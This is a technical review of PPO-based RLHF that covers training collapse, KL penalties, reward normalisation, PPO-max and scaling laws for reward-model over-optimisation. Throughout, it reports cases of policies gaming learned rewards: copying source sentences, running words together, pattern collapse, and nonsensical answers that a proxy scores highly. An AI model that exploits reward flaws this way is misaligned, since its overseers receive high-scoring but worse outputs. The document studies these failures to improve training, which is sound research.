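Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit summariser with public models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and used the same learning rate throughout, without tuning it. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion model.

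Two of the four runs with the smallest model went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from the two runs' reward, but their total reward was still higher than that of the other two. As Huang and colleagues point out, the optimisation itself worked, so these runs are clear cases of over-optimisation.

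The reward model was probably part of the cause. The smallest one agreed with human labelers on 63% of test comparisons, compared with 69% for the largest. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. But the policy and the reward model were always the same size in these experiments, so the results don't distinguish the effect of a weak reward model from that of a small policy.

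### Copied sentences and forgotten skills

Two other early problems fit none of the usual categories well. The first is that Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred the results to the human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news.

The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers took a shortcut, judging a sentence's accuracy by whether it appeared in the source. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labelers less than half the time.

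Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on whose judgement defines quality. The labelers judged the summaries to have improved, but in the researchers' view the reward was wrong from the start, because the labelers' comparisons favoured the wrong thing. Copying also made the summaries more accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model to be accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues later trained and supervised their labelers much more closely, and the labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way choices.

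The second problem is forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining data into the PPO stage, so the model kept training on ordinary text prediction while it learned from the reward.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, examined this loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, a public model with three billion weights. In their main experiments, they repeatedly sampled 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one, rather than using PPO. Translation and reading comprehension still got worse as the reward rose, so forgetting does not require a policy gradient.

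Mixing in pretraining data helped, but averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance of reward and retained skills on two of three groups of tasks. In Lin and colleagues' PPO experiments, a larger KL penalty also reduced forgetting somewhat. Forgetting therefore looks like a side effect of moving the model away from its starting point, and it can happen even when training is stable.

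### A sign error, and other mistakes that are easy to miss

The most memorable failure of the early work began when Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising their code. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent text while learning to produce the continuations labelers would like least. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

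PPO optimized the objective as coded, so curves of KL divergence or gradient norm might have looked normal. Reading a few samples would have revealed the bug. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler halt a run that has gone wrong.

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, several of which guard against mistakes that would not stop the program:

- **Dropout.** This common training technique switches off random parts of the network. If it stays on, the same token gets a different probability each time the program computes it. The KL penalty becomes unreliable, and the probability ratios are no longer 1 at the first update.
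- **Padding.** Programs fill short answers with a padding token. If the padding token is the same as the token that ends an answer, training ignores both, and the model never learns to stop.
- **The position of the score.** The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end token. In one example that score was 0.65, but the output two tokens earlier was −1.83, and most earlier outputs were lower still.
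- **Answers that never end.** An answer with no end token has no meaningful score, so the program gives it a fixed reward of −1. This also teaches the policy to be brief.

Huang and colleagues mostly explain why getting these details wrong would do harm, without measuring how much. They did measure the effect of reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it.

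Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for both the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network, which clearly increased the reward. They explain that this stops updates to the critic from damaging the pretrained policy early in training. Shared layers caused similar problems in some Atari games. Stiennon and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked better when they stored the weights at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit.

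### Collapse in a three-billion-weight model

Lin and colleagues give the fullest description of a training collapse. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B with PPO on Anthropic's published comparisons, using TRL, a public code library. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, hoping to make PPO steadier. Some runs still failed abruptly. The model would refuse to answer or break off mid-sentence, the average answer became shorter, and the reward dropped.

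The KL penalty coefficient, β, had a large effect. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller β led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. They also found training unstable with batches of 128 or 2,048 answers and settled on 512. Two passes over each batch worked best. Even with these settings, the reward level varied, so they trained with three seeds and kept the best model.

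A weak KL penalty also makes over-optimisation more likely, but here the reward itself fell, so errors in the reward model alone do not explain the failure. The weak penalty may have let the policy reach unfamiliar kinds of text faster than the critic could learn to predict their scores, which made the advantages unreliable.

The critic's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time, which fits this account. But the critic's predictions would also become wrong if the policy failed first and suddenly wrote different answers, so the timing does not show which failed first. Raising the critic's learning rate, lowering it and changing it during training all made little difference.

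One trick did help when a run collapsed. The team went back three iterations, reset the critic, trained only the critic for one iteration, and then continued. The model usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first. The old critic may have caused the collapse, but the team also restored an earlier policy, which may explain the benefit instead. Running the same procedure with the old critic would have helped separate the two explanations.

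Lin and colleagues also suspect that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, may reach a higher reward for the same reason: it can keep training where the full model would have collapsed. That would fit an explanation based on how far each update moves the policy.

### Anthropic's unexplained unstable runs

Bai and colleagues stopped some of their runs early because they "became unstable", and found that smaller models were generally harder to stabilise. They don't describe the instability. It could have been a fall in reward, a jump in KL divergence or erratic scores, so it is unclear whether training collapsed in these runs.

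The team suggests that the trouble in smaller models may have come from unreliable reward scores. Almost all the comparisons contained answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text like that of a tiny model. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by collecting comparisons of small models' answers. The trouble in smaller models is still evidence against the idea that larger models are less stable. The smallest model was also the one that failed in Huang and colleagues' work.

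Bai and colleagues also used a KL penalty far below the level at which Lin and colleagues' model collapsed. Their β was 0.001, which subtracts only 0.1 points from the reward at a KL divergence of 100, and they suspected that they did not need the penalty at all. So 0.05 is not a general threshold for collapse.

One reason is that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving β. Reward models trained on different data can produce very different spreads of scores, so a β of 0.05 may be a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another. The two teams also used different models, learning rates and answer lengths, any of which may matter.

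### Is PPO more sensitive here than in games?

None of these teams measured whether PPO is less stable with human feedback than in other fields. A fair test would start from a well-tuned set-up in each field, change its settings by the same proportions, and repeat the runs with many random seeds. But runs on language models took a lot of computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

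The teams also worked with quite different settings:

| | Weights in the policy | β | Passes per batch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries; adjusted during training for style | 4 | 0.000007 to 0.000014 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 4 | 0.000015 and 0.000007 |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | 0.001 | 1, 2 or 4 | 1% of the pretraining rate |
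| Huang and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | 0.05 | 4 | 0.000003 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.05 or more | 2 | 0.000001 |

The range of settings that worked suggests that PPO is less delicate than it is reputed to be. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for three model sizes, and only two of their twelve runs went badly wrong. Even those two were successes by the reward that PPO was maximising. But Lin and colleagues' set-up became unstable when they made the batch four times larger or four times smaller. PPO's sensitivity to its settings was similarly uneven on the simulated robots, where one learning rate suited every task but a wider policy network could ruin the score.

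Random seeds mattered in both fields. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For their style tasks they therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 and the KL divergence is 15, e would be 0.5 but is capped at 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes about 35 such steps, so the correction is gradual. It controls how far the policy drifts, but two runs that drift equally far can still learn different things. The team blamed randomness in reinforcement learning for one poor descriptive model, and warned that an apparent advantage of collecting comparisons throughout training might be largely noise.

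The fields may even differ in which changes are harmful. In the Atari experiments, more passes over each batch made PPO collapse sooner. Bai and colleagues report that more passes usually made training more stable for their chat models, though they give no figures. Lin and colleagues found two passes best. These results may not contradict each other, because the runs differ in length, batch size, learning rate and what "stable" means.

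Selecting the best runs makes the comparison harder still. Lin and colleagues kept the best of three PPO runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with three to ten seeds and kept the most accurate, because the order of the data and the initial weights of the model's last layer affected the result. Both are sensible ways to get a good model, but they make the published results look more stable than the training was. Huang and colleagues kept all four seeds, so the failure of two small models is visible in their results.

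## Fudan's search for the settings that keep PPO stable

Most early RLHF teams published the settings that had worked for them and said less about the ones that hadn't. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tried PPO's usual tricks one by one on a chat model with seven billion weights. They found that most of the tricks only postponed the failure, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed long runs.

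Their base model was OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA with extra pretraining on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it on a million instructions and conversations, and trained a reward model on 30,000 comparisons by professional annotators. For PPO they assembled 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about avoiding harm. In each round they sampled 128 answers and trained on 32 at a time. The policy's learning rate was 0.0000005, the critic's was about three times higher, and λ was 0.9.

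Where the reward model's scores differed most from the Chinese annotators' preferences, it gave higher scores to longer answers that contained invented facts. An English version, trained on Anthropic's comparisons, gave lower scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. Accuracy on test comparisons was also an incomplete guide to the reward model's usefulness. Accuracy rose only slowly after the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, yet PPO did poorly when the team started it from the 200-step reward model.

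### Pattern collapse

In the plain PPO run, the loss settled smoothly and the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 came to judge the answers as worse. Training had pushed the policy to use the same few ways of writing everywhere, because the reward model scored them highly. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse".

Despite its name, pattern collapse was over-optimisation. PPO was optimising its objective as intended and the reward never fell, so a more efficient optimiser would only have reached the bad answers sooner. In the training collapse that Lin and colleagues saw, by contrast, the reward dropped and answers broke off mid-sentence.

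Three other curves did reveal the problem, as answers grew longer, KL divergence rose, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Here it fell because the policy had come to assign very high probability to its few patterns.

The spread of scores on held-out prompts stayed the same throughout the stable period, then developed a long tail of unusually high scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answers had moved outside the range of text that the reward model could judge. They recommend watching perplexity, length and KL divergence rather than the reward or the loss. Early in training, though, length and perplexity changed in much the same way under every setting, so a small change in either is a weak warning sign.

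### What delayed the failure and what prevented it

**Reward scaling** divides each reward by a running standard deviation. Engstrom and colleagues found that it made a large difference on simulated robots. In Fudan's runs, the curves looked the same with and without it.

Two differences help reconcile these results. A robot's reward is what its designers want, so a trick that raises the reward improves the robot. Fudan's PPO raised the reward easily, and the trouble came from raising it too far. The chat model's critic also started from the reward model's weights, so its predictions may already have been on roughly the right scale, whereas a robot's critic starts from random weights.

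**Reward normalisation and clipping** goes further. It subtracts the mean score, divides by the standard deviation, and cuts off whatever lies beyond a threshold δ:

r̃ = clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

With δ at 0.3, training was steadier for a while. But length, KL divergence and the other measures kept drifting upwards, and Zheng and colleagues expected the same pattern collapse in a longer run. Looser thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but its answers were no better.

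Clipping only delays the problem, probably because its limits move with the average score. Suppose scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At δ = 0.3, every answer above 2.3 earns the same reward, so the policy gains nothing from scoring higher than that. But once its average score has risen to 3, the limit is 3.3, and the policy can again earn more reward by raising its scores.

**Advantage clipping** applies the same treatment to the advantages, which are calculated using the critic's estimates. A strict limit steadied training in a similar way but was harder to tune. Combining several of these tricks could also make training worse, because changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the critic's loss, so the team advises against mixing them freely.

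The KL penalty made the clearest difference. With its coefficient β at 0.05, training stayed stable for much longer, and the answers improved while KL divergence remained close to zero. The larger β was, the lower the rewards and the less the drift. All of these runs fluctuated at the start.

Bai and colleagues had used a β fifty times smaller and doubted that they needed the penalty at all. Part of the gap may come from the different scales of the two groups' reward scores, and the quality of the reward models may matter too. Anthropic's larger reward models had been harder to over-optimise, and there is more reason to keep a policy close to its starting point when the reward model is weak.

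**The entropy bonus** was the only other constraint that produced long stable runs, but the team had to cap it, and changing the cap by 10% made training collapse. Even when the bonus worked, it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, so they recommend the penalty.

The parts that PPO is best known for had little influence:

- Different values of ε, the limit on the probability ratio, gave similar results, and none provided the stability of the KL penalty.
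- Capping the size of the gradient made no difference that the team could distinguish.
- Setting λ to 0 made the advantages less noisy but numerically less stable, while setting it to 1 made them noisier.

This is unsurprising, since clipping limits only the change made on one batch, while the KL penalty grows as small changes add up.

Zheng and colleagues also tried computing the probability ratio against the reference model instead of the latest sampling policy. They expected this to do serious harm, but it only caused fluctuations late in training. Together with a KL penalty, it made training steadier still, but the final model was worse.

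**Starting weights** mattered more for the policy than for the critic. Without supervised fine-tuning, the policy's command of language deteriorated badly under PPO. A critic that started from the fine-tuned chat model ended up about as good as one that started from the reward model. Training the critic alone before PPO began gave a smoother start, because the policy's first updates then rested on better advantages. (In long mathematical reasoning, the critic's starting weights can matter far more.)

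### PPO-max

The group combined its preferred settings into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards using running averages and adds the KL penalty. It starts the critic from the reward model, trains it before the policy, and clips its loss. It also limits the size of the gradient and keeps only a small store of recent samples. A 10,000-step run stayed stable throughout.

Annotators then compared PPO-max models with the fine-tuned models they had started from. On English prompts about harm, they preferred the PPO-max model's answer 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5%; the rest were ties. On prompts about helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. GPT-4's judgments were similar. GPT-4 also compared both kinds of model with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT on prompts about harm. The PPO-max models lost to ChatGPT less often than the fine-tuned models did, with losses falling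 from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese.

PPO-max did not remove every side effect. The Chinese model scored lower than before on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 exam questions. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage recovered much of the loss, as OpenAI had found with InstructGPT.

These evaluations show that PPO-max produced better chat models than supervised fine-tuning alone, but not that it needs all of its parts, because the annotators never compared it with plain PPO plus a KL penalty of 0.05. The group ran most of its tests of individual settings on a subset of its Chinese data, and stopped them once it could compare the methods. It also worked mainly with one model size, and says it aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

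### Did the tricks work for others?

Later tests agree with Fudan that normalising and clipping the reward do not stop over-optimisation. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and several treatments of the reward. Another language model then compared the results with the fine-tuned starting model, with a correction for answer length:

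| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the gap to a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

Normalising or clipping the reward left answers more than three times as long as the starting model's. Fu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt. The new reward has a fixed upper limit of 1, unlike Fudan's clipping limits, which can move. It flattens out once the policy's answer scores clearly higher than the reference answer.

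Part of the benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty relative to the reward. The slope of the sigmoid σ is at most 0.25, so an extra point from the reward model adds at most a quarter of a point to the policy's reward, while the KL penalty stays the same. Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores also shrinks each point. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score but improved the win rate, which supports Fudan over Bai and colleagues.

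They also think that very large rewards harm the critic, because the critic's loss was much steadier with their method. The method made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. If they are right, the same inflated scores can both push the policy in the wrong direction and make its advantage estimates unreliable.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024) reported less encouraging results for PPO-max in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. They trained a seven-billion-weight model at the Russian company SaluteDevices, using Fudan's running normalisation of scores, and training "often diverged suddenly". Normalising the advantages within each batch worked much better, although Fudan had advised correcting the reward instead.

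Their fix, normalising the advantages, caused a slower problem. Normalised advantages have the same spread even when the policy has nothing left to learn. If the real differences between answers shrink from about 1 point to 0.01, normalisation makes them a hundred times larger, and most of what it enlarges is noise. The gradient therefore stayed about as large as before but became chaotic, and the model gradually deteriorated. Kutalev and Markoff had to stop training early or lower the learning rate.

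They don't say whether "diverged" means that the reward fell, so this may or may not have been a training collapse. Their reward model was also poor. An early version, trained on other models' answers, agreed with human judges on only 56% of pairs of answers written by the model they wanted to train. But changing the normalisation was apparently enough to stop the sudden failures, which suggests that the poor reward model was not the only cause.

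### Scores that are comparable only within a prompt

Kutalev and Markoff blame the instability on large swings in the average and range of the scores. They point out that a very good answer to one prompt might score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. This is possible because people only compare answers to the same prompt.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, turned this into a formal argument about PPO. Take a reward model r and add an amount c that depends only on the prompt x:

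r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The loss that trains the reward model depends on r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), so c(x) cancels out, and r and r′ fit any set of such human comparisons equally well. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO nevertheless makes different updates with r′ than with r if the critic starts from the same weights.

Suppose a batch contains two prompts, A and B, with two answers each. The worse answer scores 1 and the better one 3, and the critic predicts 2 for both prompts. Now add 10 to both scores for prompt B and leave the critic as it was:

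| Answer | Original score | Original advantage | New score | New advantage | After batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, worse | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.18 |
| A, better | 3 | +1 | 3 | +1 | −0.78 |
| B, worse | 1 | −1 | 11 | +9 | +0.78 |
| B, better | 3 | +1 | 13 | +11 | +1.18 |

The reward model still gives the better answer to B an 88% chance of winning, but PPO now raises the probability of both answers to B. Normalising across the batch makes the updates smaller and their direction worse, because PPO then lowers the probability of the better answer to A.

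Normalising the scores instead of the advantages gives the same four numbers in the last column. Clipping them at Fudan's 0.3 would then give both answers to A a score of −0.3 and both answers to B a score of +0.3. This would remove all the information people supplied about which answer is better, until the critic learned to expect higher scores on B.

It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. For a fixed prompt, c acts like a badly chosen constant baseline, which adds noise to the gradient without changing its average, so the unwanted pushes on B's answers would cancel over enough samples.

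With λ below 1, they don't cancel completely. If the critic has not yet learned about c, a token k places before the end of the answer receives an extra advantage of λ^k · c (taking γ as 1). At λ = 0.95 and c = 10, the last token gets 10, a token 20 places earlier gets 3.6, and one 100 places earlier gets 0.06. The token that ends an answer gets the full amount because it is last, while a token that continues the answer gets less. A positive c therefore encourages the policy to stop early, and a negative c encourages it to keep writing.

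The critic limits how long this can last, because it takes the prompt as input and can learn that answers to B score higher. The critic also usually starts from the reward model's weights, so a change to the reward model may affect the critic from the beginning. The theorem keeps the critic's starting point fixed, so it matters less in practice. This would also explain why Fudan's runs were smoother after some training of the critic alone.

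Wu and colleagues' remedy, P3O, samples two answers to each prompt and learns only from the difference between their scores, so c cancels. It has no critic. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57% of the time, and P3O got more reward at the same KL divergence. But P3O also treats the whole answer as one action instead of hundreds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing c. The comparison also measures the quality of the answers rather than how often runs fail.

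Fu and colleagues' method also removes c, because it subtracts the score of another answer to the same prompt. They found that versions with this subtraction consistently did better than those without it, though they attribute the result to the slope of the sigmoid.

A cleaner test would run PPO against two kinds of reward model, one trained to predict people's choices between pairs and the other to predict their ratings. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that the scores of a model trained on ratings can't shift arbitrarily, since adding 10 to them would make its predictions wrong. Comparing the runs would show whether arbitrary differences in scores between prompts matter.

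This cause is partly specific to human feedback and partly general to PPO. With an exact reward, the critic also has to learn that the average reward differs between prompts, since easy problems are solved more often than hard ones. But if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average for any prompt lies between 0 and 1, whereas pairwise comparisons set no such bounds.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

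Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, look for the source of instability in how reward is assigned within an answer. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, but the reward model returns one number for the whole answer. If an answer contains nine good sentences and one with a serious error, a low score can lower the probability of all ten.

Their analysis starts from the advantage as the final score minus the critic's prediction. If the critic's predictions are small compared with the score, nearly every token in an answer has an advantage with the same sign. Three problems follow:

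- The tokens all push the policy in the direction set by one number, which says little about any particular choice.
- Noise in that number reaches every token, including the earliest ones.
- The gradient tends to grow with the length of the answer, so long answers have more influence on training.

This describes PPO best when λ is 1. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.95, and at that value errors in the critic would be the greater danger for early tokens.

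S2T-RLHF divides the credit in two stages. It first measures how much the score depends on each sentence by deleting single words from it, and gives the sentence a share based on the result. A small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens, within fixed limits.

Chen and colleagues tested S2T-RLHF on Gemma-2-9B with three random seeds. During the first 1,000 steps, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.0010 from one step to the next with S2T-RLHF, compared with 0.0113 with ordinary RLHF. By steps 5,000 to 6,000, the averages were 0.0072 and 0.0111. Late in training, however, S2T-RLHF drifted further from the reference model than ordinary RLHF did, and its scores varied more within a batch. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred S2T-RLHF's answers 53% of the time and ordinary RLHF's 36.5%. Each training step took 81.5% longer with S2T-RLHF.

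Dividing the score more finely did not always help. At a learning rate of 0.00001, training collapsed with two earlier methods that assign credit directly to single tokens. KL divergence kept rising while the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. Chen and colleagues present this as a single illustrative run, however. They suggest that a noisy score does more harm when a method concentrates it on a few tokens.

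Under that explanation, human feedback is partly responsible for the collapse, because the noise comes from the reward model. The lack of guidance within an answer is a more general problem, since a program that checks only the final result of a calculation also returns one number for hundreds of tokens. Chen and colleagues trained only against learned rewards, so their runs cannot show how much each problem contributed.

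## The same training with a learned reward and with the true reward

The most direct way to test whether the learned reward causes the instability is to train the same model twice, once on a reward model's scores and once on the quality those scores are meant to predict. Some researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train smaller reward models to imitate it. Others choose tasks where a program can check the answer.

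### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took the first approach at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had six billion weights and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion weights against one proxy at a time, usually with no KL penalty. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout training.

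They also tried best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing among the n answers. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Bai and colleagues' square-root pattern had described only the first of these curves. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the second:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Each method has its own α and β.

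The team found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

For PPO, the gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. The table also shows what happens if β is slightly lower:

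| d | KL divergence | Gold gain, β = 0.3 | Gold gain, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) | 4.3 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 2.0 | 5.0 (peak) |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0 | 4.7 |

Using a larger reward model had roughly the same effect as lowering β. In their PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as the size increased. In the table, reducing β by a sixth almost doubles the distance at which quality peaks.

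More comparisons helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. The PPO settings were the same throughout, so these differences came from the reward model. This is strong evidence that errors in the learned reward cause over-optimisation.

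Policy size mattered much less, at least between the two sizes tested. The larger policy, with six billion weights, began with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from training. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

The KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. This is compatible with Fudan's result, where a penalty delayed pattern collapse for a long time, because a policy that stays close enough to its starting point never reaches the KL divergence at which the gold score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the settings.

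### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model would not be enough to make quality fall. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer that scores x points above average is then better than average by

x · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If true quality and the error in the learned reward have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is one point better than average in true quality, on average. The other point is error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse as scores rise.

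Gao and colleagues think this happens because training moves the policy's answers away from the kind the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

In one of their best-of-n examples, the prompt is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was almost four times as high as the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34.

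The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes that few people would make. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Because it leaves out differences between the gold model and people, over-optimisation against real human preferences could be worse than these curves suggest.

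If outdated comparisons are the problem, collecting new ones during training should help. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the proxy k times, at evenly spaced distances, would add β · d · ln k to the gold gain. With β = 0.3, d = 10.3 and k = 4, the gain would rise from 3.1 to about 7.4. They did not run this experiment, and the estimate assumes that α and β are the same for each new proxy.

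### How much a larger set of comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) )

If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 ln N) above average. Choosing it gives a KL divergence K of about ln N − 1 from the original policy, so the gain grows with the square root of K.

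The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this simple model, give no information about any others. At most, training on them can find the best of those 2M answers, for a gain of about σ√(2 ln 2M). The lower of the two limits applies.

Adding comparisons therefore improves quality slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 25%. Allowing a KL divergence much beyond ln M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. For 300,000 comparisons, ln M is about 12.6, or less if many of the comparisons are irrelevant to a given prompt.

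To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. When the labels were noisy, ln M fit very slightly better than √(ln M). The evidence that the score grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, although √(ln M) did fit better for the larger proxies.

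Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing samples, but not PPO. The limit of 12.6 should not be used as a stopping point for PPO, because PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some of PPO's changes to the policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

### Arithmetic puzzles

*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a learned reward with the true one. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, it might write "4+6=10,10-2=8,8*3=24". The true reward is 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

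The team trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch, first on arithmetic and then on these puzzles, until it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the types it had trained on. They then continued training with PPO and no KL penalty. The model improved throughout when trained with the true reward, but with a reward model it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting accuracy.

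Before PPO, the reward model was almost as good as the true reward at choosing the best of five answers to new puzzles of a familiar type. Its choice was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the true reward. It did much worse on puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of N and K, where its choice from 20 answers was correct only 12.7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the true reward. During PPO, the policy eventually learned to write answers that were not in the reward model's training data. The reward model gave a score of 3.3 to one wrong answer, which ended in 22 instead of 24.

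The reward was not the only difference between the two runs, however. An appendix lists these settings:

| Setting | True reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Clipping limit ε | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Answers per batch | 5,120 | 45,056 |
| Penalty for unlikely tokens | None | −40 |

Most of these differences should have made the run with the reward model steadier. It had a tenth of the learning rate, stricter clipping and more data per batch. It also made 88 updates on each batch instead of 10, but with the lower learning rate the policy could move about as far per batch as in the other run.

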